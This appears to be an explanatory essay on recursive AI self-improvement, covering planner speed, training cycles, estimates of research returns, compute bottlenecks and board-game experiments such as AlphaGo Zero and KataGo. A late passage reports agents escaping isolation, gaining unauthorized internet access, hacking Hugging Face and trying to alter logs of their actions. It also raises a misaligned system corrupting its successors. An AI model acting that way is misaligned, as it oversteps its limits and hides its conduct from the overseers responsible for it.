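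Extra search can matter more when success is all or nothing. If a language model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding a solution in 1,000 attempts and about 63% in 10,000. A faster planner can then provide a target where there would have been none, as long as something can recognize the solution. For language models in general, Forethought cites estimates that using ten times as much computation when answering often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. However, many methods reach a plateau where more computation stops helping.

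When a round finishes sooner, the improved network can guide the next search sooner. In the three-move example, training on the ten-playout target and then searching for another ten playouts divides the new playouts about 4, 6 and 0 among the moves, for an average value of 0.54. Those 20 playouts achieve nearly as much as a single search of 100, but they require an extra round of training. They also leave move C with no probability, so a loop using the plain PUCT rule would not try it again.

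The best use of a faster planner therefore depends on how long training takes. Frequent rounds with short searches can work well when training is quick, but when each round requires a long training run, it makes sense to search thoroughly first.

### How much shorter a cycle can become

Take a cycle of 100 hours, in which planning takes 80 and everything else takes 20. "Everything else" includes training, checking the results and setting up the next round. With a planner k times faster and the same amount of planning, the cycle takes

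T = 80/k + 20 hours

Suppose one cycle of the loop takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent on planning. A planner ten times faster cuts the cycle to 28 hours, which makes the loop about 3.6 times faster. An instant planner would cut it to 20 hours, a speedup of 5 times. By Amdahl's law, if planning takes a share p of the cycle, a faster planner can speed up the loop by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). This limit is 2 when p is 0.5 and 20 when p is 0.95. The 80-hour figure is only an illustration, and the actual share has to be measured in training runs.

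Each improvement to the planner also makes the next one less valuable. After the first tenfold speed-up, planning takes 8 of the 28 hours. Another tenfold speed-up would save about seven hours, while halving the time for everything else would save ten.

The formula assumes that planning and training take turns. Many systems, including MuZero, run them at the same time on separate machines, so the slower stage determines how often a new network is produced. The 100-hour example would then already produce one every 80 hours. A planner four times faster would cut this to 20 hours, and further speed would help only if the developers used it to produce more or better targets. When the stages overlap, some targets also come from a search guided by an older network.

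Experiments can easily hide how long planning takes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) runs Expert Iteration in a simulated environment. In each round, the search picks the best of 100 candidates on 1,000 new problems, and training then takes 10,000 steps. The simulation clock stops while the search runs, so slow planning does not lower the measured throughput. A factory robot would have to plan while the world kept moving. The 10,000 training steps would take as long even with an instant planner.

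Simulation has a large advantage for such loops because attempts are quick. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts real-world tasks with games, where an AI system can run through potentially billions of attempts, and notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. If a task needs a week of real events to reveal whether a plan worked, a faster planner does not shorten that week.

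### A one-off speed-up and a compounding one

A new chip or a better search program may make planning ten times faster, but if nothing else changes, every later cycle takes the same 28 hours, so progress becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Samuel's pruning techniques were a speed-up of this kind.

The speed-up would compound only if each round of training made the next round's planning faster. If planning takes 80 hours of a 100-hour cycle and halves every round, while the other 20 hours stay fixed, successive cycles take 100, 60, 40 and 30 hours, and approach 20. They would shrink towards zero only if planning were the whole cycle.

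| | Planner never changes | Planner 10 times faster from the start | Planning time halves each round | Planning is the whole cycle and halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100 hours | 28 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Round 2 | 100 | 28 | 60 | 50 |
| Round 3 | 100 | 28 | 40 | 25 |
| Round 4 | 100 | 28 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Total for 10 rounds | 1,000 | 280 | about 360 | about 200 |

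The loop with the one-off improvement takes less time to finish ten rounds than the compounding loop with the fixed 20 hours. The compounding loop catches up only at round 20, when both have taken 560 hours. Over a short record, a loop that has sped up once may look more impressive than one that is still speeding up. An observer would need to know how long several successive cycles took to tell the two apart.

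In the last column, an endless series of rounds would fit into 200 hours because the calculation assumes that nothing in the cycle has a minimum duration. If each round had even a small minimum time, only a finite number would fit. With one hour of unavoidable work per round, for example, the loop could never complete more than one round an hour.

The other stages may get faster too. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers this for a broader loop, in which AI systems do all of AI research and each generation needs a new training run. Its median estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though this depends on how quickly research returns diminish. Retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it. The number of doublings rises from five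 to six, because developers can use one of them to train an equally capable model in half the time.

This reasoning assumes that halving a training run's computation can halve its duration, and that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. In a spreadsheet model that instead starts with a 100-day run at the moment of full automation, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, or about twice as long with a 30-day run. The length of the slowest stage when the loop begins therefore matters a good deal, even if that stage can shrink later.

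Shorter cycles do not guarantee faster improvement, because each round may also achieve less. In the three-move example, the second round's gain was half the first. If gains keep halving while the cycles take 100, 60, 40 and 30 hours, the improvement per hour falls from the start. If each gain is instead 80% of the one before, the improvement per hour rises by about 70% by the fourth round. It then declines, because the gains keep shrinking but the cycles can hardly get any shorter.

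### What must hold for the gains to compound

For speed and quality to compound, a better network has to improve the next search or reduce the compute it needs. The network also has to learn from the improved targets during training, and verification has to keep up with the number and difficulty of the targets.

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports on a robot system in which training made later planning cheaper. An agent built on a language model handles the parts of a task that a fast policy network cannot do. After the policy trained on the system's own successful runs, the agent could hand over to it earlier, and the system made about 40% fewer calls to the language model across 50 simulated tasks. A second round, on 30 of the tasks, cut the cost and time per attempt by a further 18% to 27%, while the success rate stayed above 98%. The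 next round of data collection would therefore cost less. But two rounds are too few to show a trend, and the tasks stayed the same, so the policy could take over more and more of a fixed amount of work.

A system that moves on to harder problems may need more planning for each target. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects this to happen once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, developers can improve their data by collecting expert demonstrations and existing software. After that, AI systems must construct examples better than any that exist, partly by thinking for longer. Forethought argues that this slows every step by roughly the same proportion, so a process that would have accelerated still does. If every step took 50% longer, the cycles of 100, 60, 40 and 30 hours would become 150, 90, 60 and 45 hours.

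The argument depends on that proportion staying constant. Suppose each round makes the planner twice as fast but the next set of targets needs twice as much search. Planning then takes 80 hours every time, and the cycle never gets shorter. The system might still improve at a steady pace, but faster planning would not speed up the loop. A central question is therefore whether difficulty grows more slowly than the planner improves, and the answer may differ between fields.

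Training can also fail to turn the planner's better moves into a better network. Forethought recounts that AlphaGo Zero stopped improving after 40 days, when the network alone could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the network with search would do. The program was still much stronger with search, at an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, than without it, at 3,055.

A larger network might learn more. Branwen pointed out that the apprentice in Expert Iteration need not be the same network each time, so developers can train a larger one from scratch on the latest targets. But a network with twice as many parameters needs roughly twice the computation for each step of reasoning, so planning becomes slower unless the network reaches an equally good answer in half as many steps. Forethought lists rapidly growing networks among the ways such a loop could fail for language models,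 along with an early plateau and rounds that take too long.

Checking can become the slowest stage if the planner produces more targets. Suppose that checking takes 10 of the 20 non-planning hours. If developers use a tenfold faster planner to produce ten times as many targets, checking them with the same equipment takes 100 hours. The cycle becomes longer than before, although the system has more to learn from in each round. Adding machines can solve this for software tests, but laboratory experiments and human reviews are harder to scale up.

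The checker's accuracy matters as much as the planner's speed. A checker might accept every correct solution and one incorrect solution in 1,000. About one accepted answer in 1,000 would then be wrong on problems that the model solves half the time, but about half would be wrong on problems that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. A faster planner would produce this training data more quickly, with the same proportion of errors. As the loop moves to harder problems, a checker that was good enough in earlier rounds can therefore begin to fill the training data with errors, even though it has not become less accurate.

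## Growth models of repeated improvement

A loop that trains one network is part of a larger loop, in which AI systems also write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Economists use a few equations to describe whether each improvement in this larger loop speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. The equations leave out how any particular system learns.

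The simplest version has two quantities. Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI work that a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. A faster planner raises it, because the same chips then do more reasoning per hour. Cumulative research input, R, is all the research effort spent so far. The model assumes that

A ∝ Rʳ and dR/dt ∝ A

The exponent r is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles when R doubles. If r is 2, doubling R makes the software four times as efficient. The second relation assumes that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per month.

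To double A, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But research also goes twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the doubling times are as follows.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
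| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Endless series | about 41 months | no limit | no limit |

With r = 1, the extra efficiency exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and the software improves at a constant rate. With r = 0.5, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

No real process could follow the first column to its end. The sixth doubling would take about two months, but a large training run can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). As with the training cycles, a minimum time per round rules out infinite growth by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that larger improvements per round cannot get around this limit. It also gives equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, whose solutions outgrow every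 exponential but never become infinite in finite time. A value of r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates for a while, until some other limit stops the acceleration.

How far r is above 1 also matters. In the simple model, the pace of progress doubles after r/(r − 1) doublings of software efficiency, or two doublings when r is 2 and six when r is 1.2. For the pace to increase tenfold, software must become 100 times as efficient if r is 2 and a million times as efficient if r is 1.2.

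Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes 12 months, a tenfold rise takes about eight years at r = 1.2 and three years at r = 1.9. To reach it in 18 months, the model needs a first doubling of about two months at r = 1.2, or five to six months at r = 1.9. The size of the initial jump in pace when AI takes over the research therefore matters as much as r.

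### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input. For example, Tadepalli (2026) assumes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each year AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of input, so r is about 1.07.

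Others have made the same comparison with different data. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data from several fields of software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used data from computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues used data from chess programs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of published papers.

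| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

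Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, and the true uncertainty is wider. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of language-processing papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only company staff misses academic research input, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

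They also tried a second measure of input, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. In logarithmic units per year, compute grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. For language models, the choice of input measure alone can therefore move the estimate of r from well above 1 to just below it.

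Efficiency growth is just as hard to estimate. The highest of the four estimates Tadepalli pools comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. The lowest comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, counting only gains that do not depend on scale. Dividing the highest estimate by staff growth gives an r of about 1.4, while dividing the lowest by the same staff growth gives about 0.1.

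The simple model also assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would match a leading AI researcher, and distinguishes efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Gains in efficiency alone are not enough, because the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If capability grows without gains in efficiency, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Sustained acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

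To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take skilled people. With the baseline figures, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs come from weak historical data and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

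Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume an r of 1. On their rough calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on a broad index of AI capability raises research effort by at least 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9% and think it is rising. That would mean progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the 9% figure relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

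### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Many ideas in AI research have to be tested in experiments, which use chips. If the amount of hardware stays fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this objection through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well research labor can replace computing power. Their conditions for explosive growth with fixed hardware fall into three cases:

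- If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and r above 1 is enough.
- If σ is exactly 1, growth explodes only if (1 − γ)r is above 1, where γ is the share of research spending that goes to compute.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits how much research can happen per month. Growth then explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

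The middle case already requires a high r. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two-thirds, so r would have to exceed 3. Equivalently, the adjustment divides their estimates of r by three, which leaves all of them below 1.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works out how severe the limit would be when σ is below 1. He assumes compute and labor matter equally at the start, then lets the supply of labor become infinite.

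| σ | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

A well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, progress would be limited to five or six times its present pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

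Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labor substitute easily, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. On this test, they estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough to remove the bottleneck.

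They then repeated the test, assuming that the number of experiments close in size to the largest models is what matters. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, a value the model doesn't allow, though it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The size of the fraction doesn't affect the estimates if it was constant, but the estimates could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

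Davidson has several replies to the objection. Studies of manufacturing usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher because production methods adapt over time, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganize their work in days.

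Davidson also argues that software progress allows more experiments, since doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many at a given level of capability. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier are informative, because the same advance makes the frontier model more capable too. He answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so large experiments have become scarcer over ten years without progress slowing. That is evidence against a strict limit, though a single company that expands its whole budget can keep running as many experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size.

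Chan and colleagues ask readers to imagine today's researchers being ten times fewer or slower. AI progress would probably slow dramatically, which suggests that faster researchers would speed it up. Both effects are consistent with a tight bottleneck that could soon limit the gains from faster thinking. With σ at about 0.7, Davidson's formula implies that researchers ten times slower would cut progress to a quarter of its present pace, while researchers ten times faster would raise it only 2.4-fold.

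Evidence on past algorithms favors the skeptics. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the advances that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The retraining study that Tadepalli cites attributes a 2,700-fold gain, out of a total of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, to changes whose benefit grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Computing power was growing throughout the period, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that exploited it, and they might have found different ones if computing power had been fixed.

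Current AI agents use their chips poorly. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured agents on nine research tasks with simulated chips and found that 52% of chip time went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary runs, while the chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Perfect planning could therefore almost double the useful work per chip on these tasks, which the researchers chose because the waste persisted. That would be a one-time gain, since no plan can use more than 100% of the hardware.

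*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips for eight research problems. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that poor experiment design was limiting the agent. So better planning can help more than better hardware at first. The result is little evidence about an agent that already designs experiments well, which is the case the bottleneck argument addresses.

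Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so hardware would not stop the acceleration early on but might stop it after efficiency had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that, at some point, software improvements made within a single year will alone be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data will settle the dispute. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measuring how many useful algorithms each group finds. If the groups with little compute did nearly as well, that would suggest the compute bottleneck is weak. Other experiments could test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms.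 If progress depended mostly on data, a software-only explosion would be less likely.

Checking whether a result holds at the largest scale takes a training run of that scale, which few organizations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign both labor and compute to their own teams, perhaps with AI agents as the labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

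Some of the missing numbers can be collected without an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of their research budgets that companies spend running AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, as well as how much of the research AI performs and how quickly algorithms improve.

### Less time to correct mistakes

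Suppose a company needs six months to notice a fault in its AI systems, find the cause and fix it. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, efficiency rises by 40% or 50% in the first six months, whether r is 0.5, 1 or 2. In the six months from the start of the fifth doubling, however, efficiency grows by 3% if r is 0.5, by about 40% if r is 1, and nearly sixfold if r is 2. If r is 2, a correction that would have arrived in time during the first doubling would now apply to systems that the company had long since replaced.

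The claim that the available time shrinks is the part of the risk argument that depends on r staying above 1, and it also depends on safeguards staying slow. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well, and that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity could keep pace with each other because both work mostly in software. Defenders are worse off in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. Legislation and public debate cannot speed up much either.

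A fast but steady pace can also leave too little time for correction. If automation cut the doubling time from 12 months to three and r were 1, efficiency would grow fourfold during each six-month correction. Even with r at 0.5, doublings of three, six and 12 months would make the software eight times as efficient in 21 months, although progress would be slowing. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Such jumps can occur even if r does not exceed 1.

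Handing research over to AI systems creates other risks, however fast progress is. People who no longer do the work may lose the skill to check it, and a misaligned system could deliberately corrupt its successors. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that happened without an intelligence explosion, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

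Slowing the loop would therefore address only some of the dangers. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6% from the baseline estimate is enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, no matter how quickly capability improves. AI would still improve, and companies could still hand over more of their research to systems they struggle to oversee.

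## Experiments with board games

The growth models rely on historical data, and nobody can rerun history with one factor changed. With board games, a researcher can run that kind of test by giving two copies of a program the same amount of computation, changing how one plans during training, and then having them play each other.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The first run started from a network with random weights and lasted three days. In each round, Silver and colleagues had the best network so far play 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 playouts per move. A newly trained network replaced it only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small, but the gains added up quickly. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained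 for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on four of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The 100–0 score reflects both the loop and people's redesign of the network. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same set of games. The newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

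Another comparison used two networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves of human experts, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games. The human-trained network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The difference in playing strength therefore came from what each network had trained on.

A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days. Its program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. But it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors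 (GPUs). The training loop had compressed roughly that much planning into a network that chose its moves without looking ahead.

After 40 days of training, search still raised the program's rating by 2,130 Elo points, so it was finding better moves that the network could learn from.

AlphaGo Zero also started with more than random weights. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied, including the exact rules, a scoring method, and the layout of the board and its symmetries. Before the 40-day run, the developers themselves improved the system's learning process by retuning the search settings, using the network from the three-day run.

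*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more games with a generic version, AlphaZero, so the method does not depend on anything specific to Go. It had exact rules in all three games, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform on tasks where nobody can specify what counts as winning.

### More games or longer searches

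With a fixed amount of computation, a program can play many games with short searches or fewer games with long ones. KataGo, Wu's 2019 Go program, does some of both. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) explains that the two parts of the network need different things.

A game of 200 moves supplies up to 200 targets for the policy network but only one result for the value network to learn from. Playing more games therefore helps the value network, even if the moves are a little worse. The policy network needs longer searches, because the visit counts from a short search mostly repeat the move probabilities the network already produced.

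Wu's solution is called playout cap randomization. On a random quarter of turns, KataGo ran a full search, which stopped when its tree held 600 positions. On the other turns, it stopped at 100. It trained only on the turns with a full search. After two days, the limits rose to 1,000 and 200.

The average search under the first setting uses 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts. The same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 playouts on every turn. It produces only two-thirds as many full-search targets, but they come from a much wider range of games.

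Wu tested the mixture of playout limits in training runs of about two days, comparing it with fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts. The mixture learned faster than any of them. It reached 1,329 Elo, against 1,242 without it, a difference that corresponds to winning about 62% of games. The version without it needed 1.37 times as much training to reach 1,242. Wu also removed other features one at a time.

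| Feature removed | Elo after about two days | Training time compared with full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced tries of neglected moves, later pruned from the targets | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Network layers that summarize the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1,139 | 1.65 |
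| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1,168 | 1.55 |

KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. It passed ELF's final strength after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with about 74 for ELF. Playout cap randomization contributed a factor of 1.37, which is about 8% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All six factors multiply to about 9.1, and Wu attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. He also suspects that the short test runs understate several of the gains.

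The largest single gain came from training the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. The owners of the points show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not. Training therefore gets more information from each finished game without extra planning. This requires a verifier that provides details as well as the result, and scoring a finished game of Go already produces both.

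The best mixture of short and long searches also varies between games. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from scratch in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs. He tried searching a quarter of moves with 600 playouts and the rest with 150. The short searches took 43% of the search effort, but their positions did not serve as main policy targets. Braun attributes the method's failure to carry over to chess games being shorter than Go games and the value network already learning well. He went back to one limit for every move and raised it in stages from 300 to 800 playouts. He does not compare playing strength with and without this change, so it is weaker evidence than Wu's tests.

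### A direct test of speed against quality

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of AlphaZero's searches in 9×9 Go while holding the total number of playouts in training fixed, so longer searches meant fewer positions and fewer updates to the network. The paper measured how often each program beat the same opponent.

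| Playouts per move | 200 million in total | 800 million | 1,600 million | 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 16% | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| 8 | 20% | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| 16 | 15% | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| 32 | 6% | 34% | 60% | 83% |
| 64 | 5% | 15% | 34% | 72% |

Eight playouts per move worked best with the two smaller budgets and 16 with the larger ones. Two playouts were too few at any budget. Programs that used 64 playouts were still improving at the end, but they had used most of their computation on targets that were better than they needed to be at that stage.

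The table also suggests that most of the extra speed from a faster planner should go into training on more positions, with slightly longer searches. The program with eight playouts per move and 800 million in total wins 69% of its games. A planner six times faster could complete 4,800 million playouts in the same planning time. The win rate would then rise to 86% with eight playouts per move and 89% with 16, but only 72% with 64. This assumes that training can keep up with the larger flow of positions, which would be six times the old one with eight playouts per move and three times with 16.

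On the full 19×19 board, Ota and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 playouts, and 16 again gave the fastest learning. These numbers are far below KataGo's 600 to 1,000. KataGo's main run, however, used tens of times as many playouts in total as the largest budget in the table, and a stronger network probably needs a longer search to find something it has missed. The shift from eight to 16 within the table is consistent with this. If that pattern holds, a loop has to use part of each gain in planning speed for longer searches just to keep its targets useful.

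### Faster searches that did not speed up learning

Braun's chess experiments show that a better planner can fail to help the self-improvement loop it is part of. With the network held fixed, lengthening the search from 200 to 1,600 playouts raised the program's score against one opponent from 32% to 75%. Braun therefore looked for ways to get the benefit of long searches with less computation.

One attempt trained the network to predict which positions needed more search, then shifted playouts to them from easier positions. This brought the training targets about as close to those of a very deep search as making every search 18% longer would have, with slightly less compute. Yet programs trained on these targets fell roughly 60 to 100 Elo behind. Braun suggests that a target can agree with a deep search and still improve the network little, because the network already predicted the answer.

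Another attempt used a learned rule to stop searches early when further search seemed unnecessary. This cut the amount of search by about 14%, but rounds finished only about 3% sooner. Self-play and training were running at the same time on the same chips, so most of the search that was cut had not been delaying the rounds. Braun detected no difference in strength and estimated that the faster rounds were worth about one Elo point over three hours.

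He also measured the effect of running playouts in parallel. With 1,000 playouts per move, running 16 at once made matches about 11 times faster and lowered the estimated rating by 45 points, which was within the margin of error. With only 100 playouts per move, the estimated drop was about 235 points. The program chooses the path of each parallel playout without the results of the others still running, and a short search leaves few playouts to correct poor choices. Playouts per second can therefore overstate the gain in planning speed.

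### Where search helps

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied the different uses of search in MuZero separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and the full program 100%.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
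|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of look-ahead for the targets | 46.7% |
| Only to make training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it provided better targets to learn from and chose better actions. These two uses helped almost equally, and combining them helped more than either alone. Better actions lead the program into situations that a stronger player would meet, so it learns from more useful examples. Using search in the final test added little on most tasks, though Go was one of the exceptions.

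Searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance, even in Go and Sokoban. More playouts generally helped, but in many tasks too many made the learned policy worse. Giving trained programs up to 625 playouts in the final test, instead of the usual number, also lowered the median score by about five percentage points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long simulated sequences.

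The problem persisted even with a perfect model. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the programs the real simulator and replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, performance collapsed. The value network had rarely been trained on the results of actions that the policy would never choose, so its estimates there were poor. Breadth-first search relied on those estimates anyway, so planning faster would only have produced the bad decisions sooner.

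Ota and colleagues removed search from training altogether. Their program, KLENT, uses a network to estimate the value of every move directly, then calculates a policy target that favors high-value moves while staying close to the current policy and keeping some randomness. In 9×9 Go, KLENT won 89% of its games after 800 million position evaluations. AlphaZero needed 3.2 to 4 billion to reach about the same level, even with its best search length.

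The advantage was smaller in games with few legal moves, such as a simplified shogi and chess on a 5×5 board. It was also smaller when measured in hours instead of evaluations: in 9×9 Go, KLENT passed the reference opponent in a little over 25% less time than the search-based programs. The result shows that at modest budgets, a loop can get good targets with less compute from a better learning rule than from planning, though Ota and colleagues do not claim that KLENT would still win with thousands of GPUs. KLENT still played better when it searched during a match.

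For the loop to be recursive, a better network also has to gain more from the same amount of search. Braun found some evidence that it does. He trained a small network to imitate a larger one and had them play each other with equal numbers of playouts. The larger network's lead grew from 176 Elo with 25 playouts each to 258 with 250, so more search did not make up for the small network's errors. Braun warns that the larger network in this test had trouble finishing won games, so the exact figures may not apply to his final program.

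### What ten times more computation buys

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Branwen used these measurements to argue that the gains from search flatten.

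For the best agents at each budget, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. Each 500-point gain takes ten times as much computation as the one before, but Elo is logarithmic, and 500 points multiply the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by about 18. A rating curve therefore cannot be converted directly into the returns parameter r, because calculating r requires a measure of how much more research a system can do.

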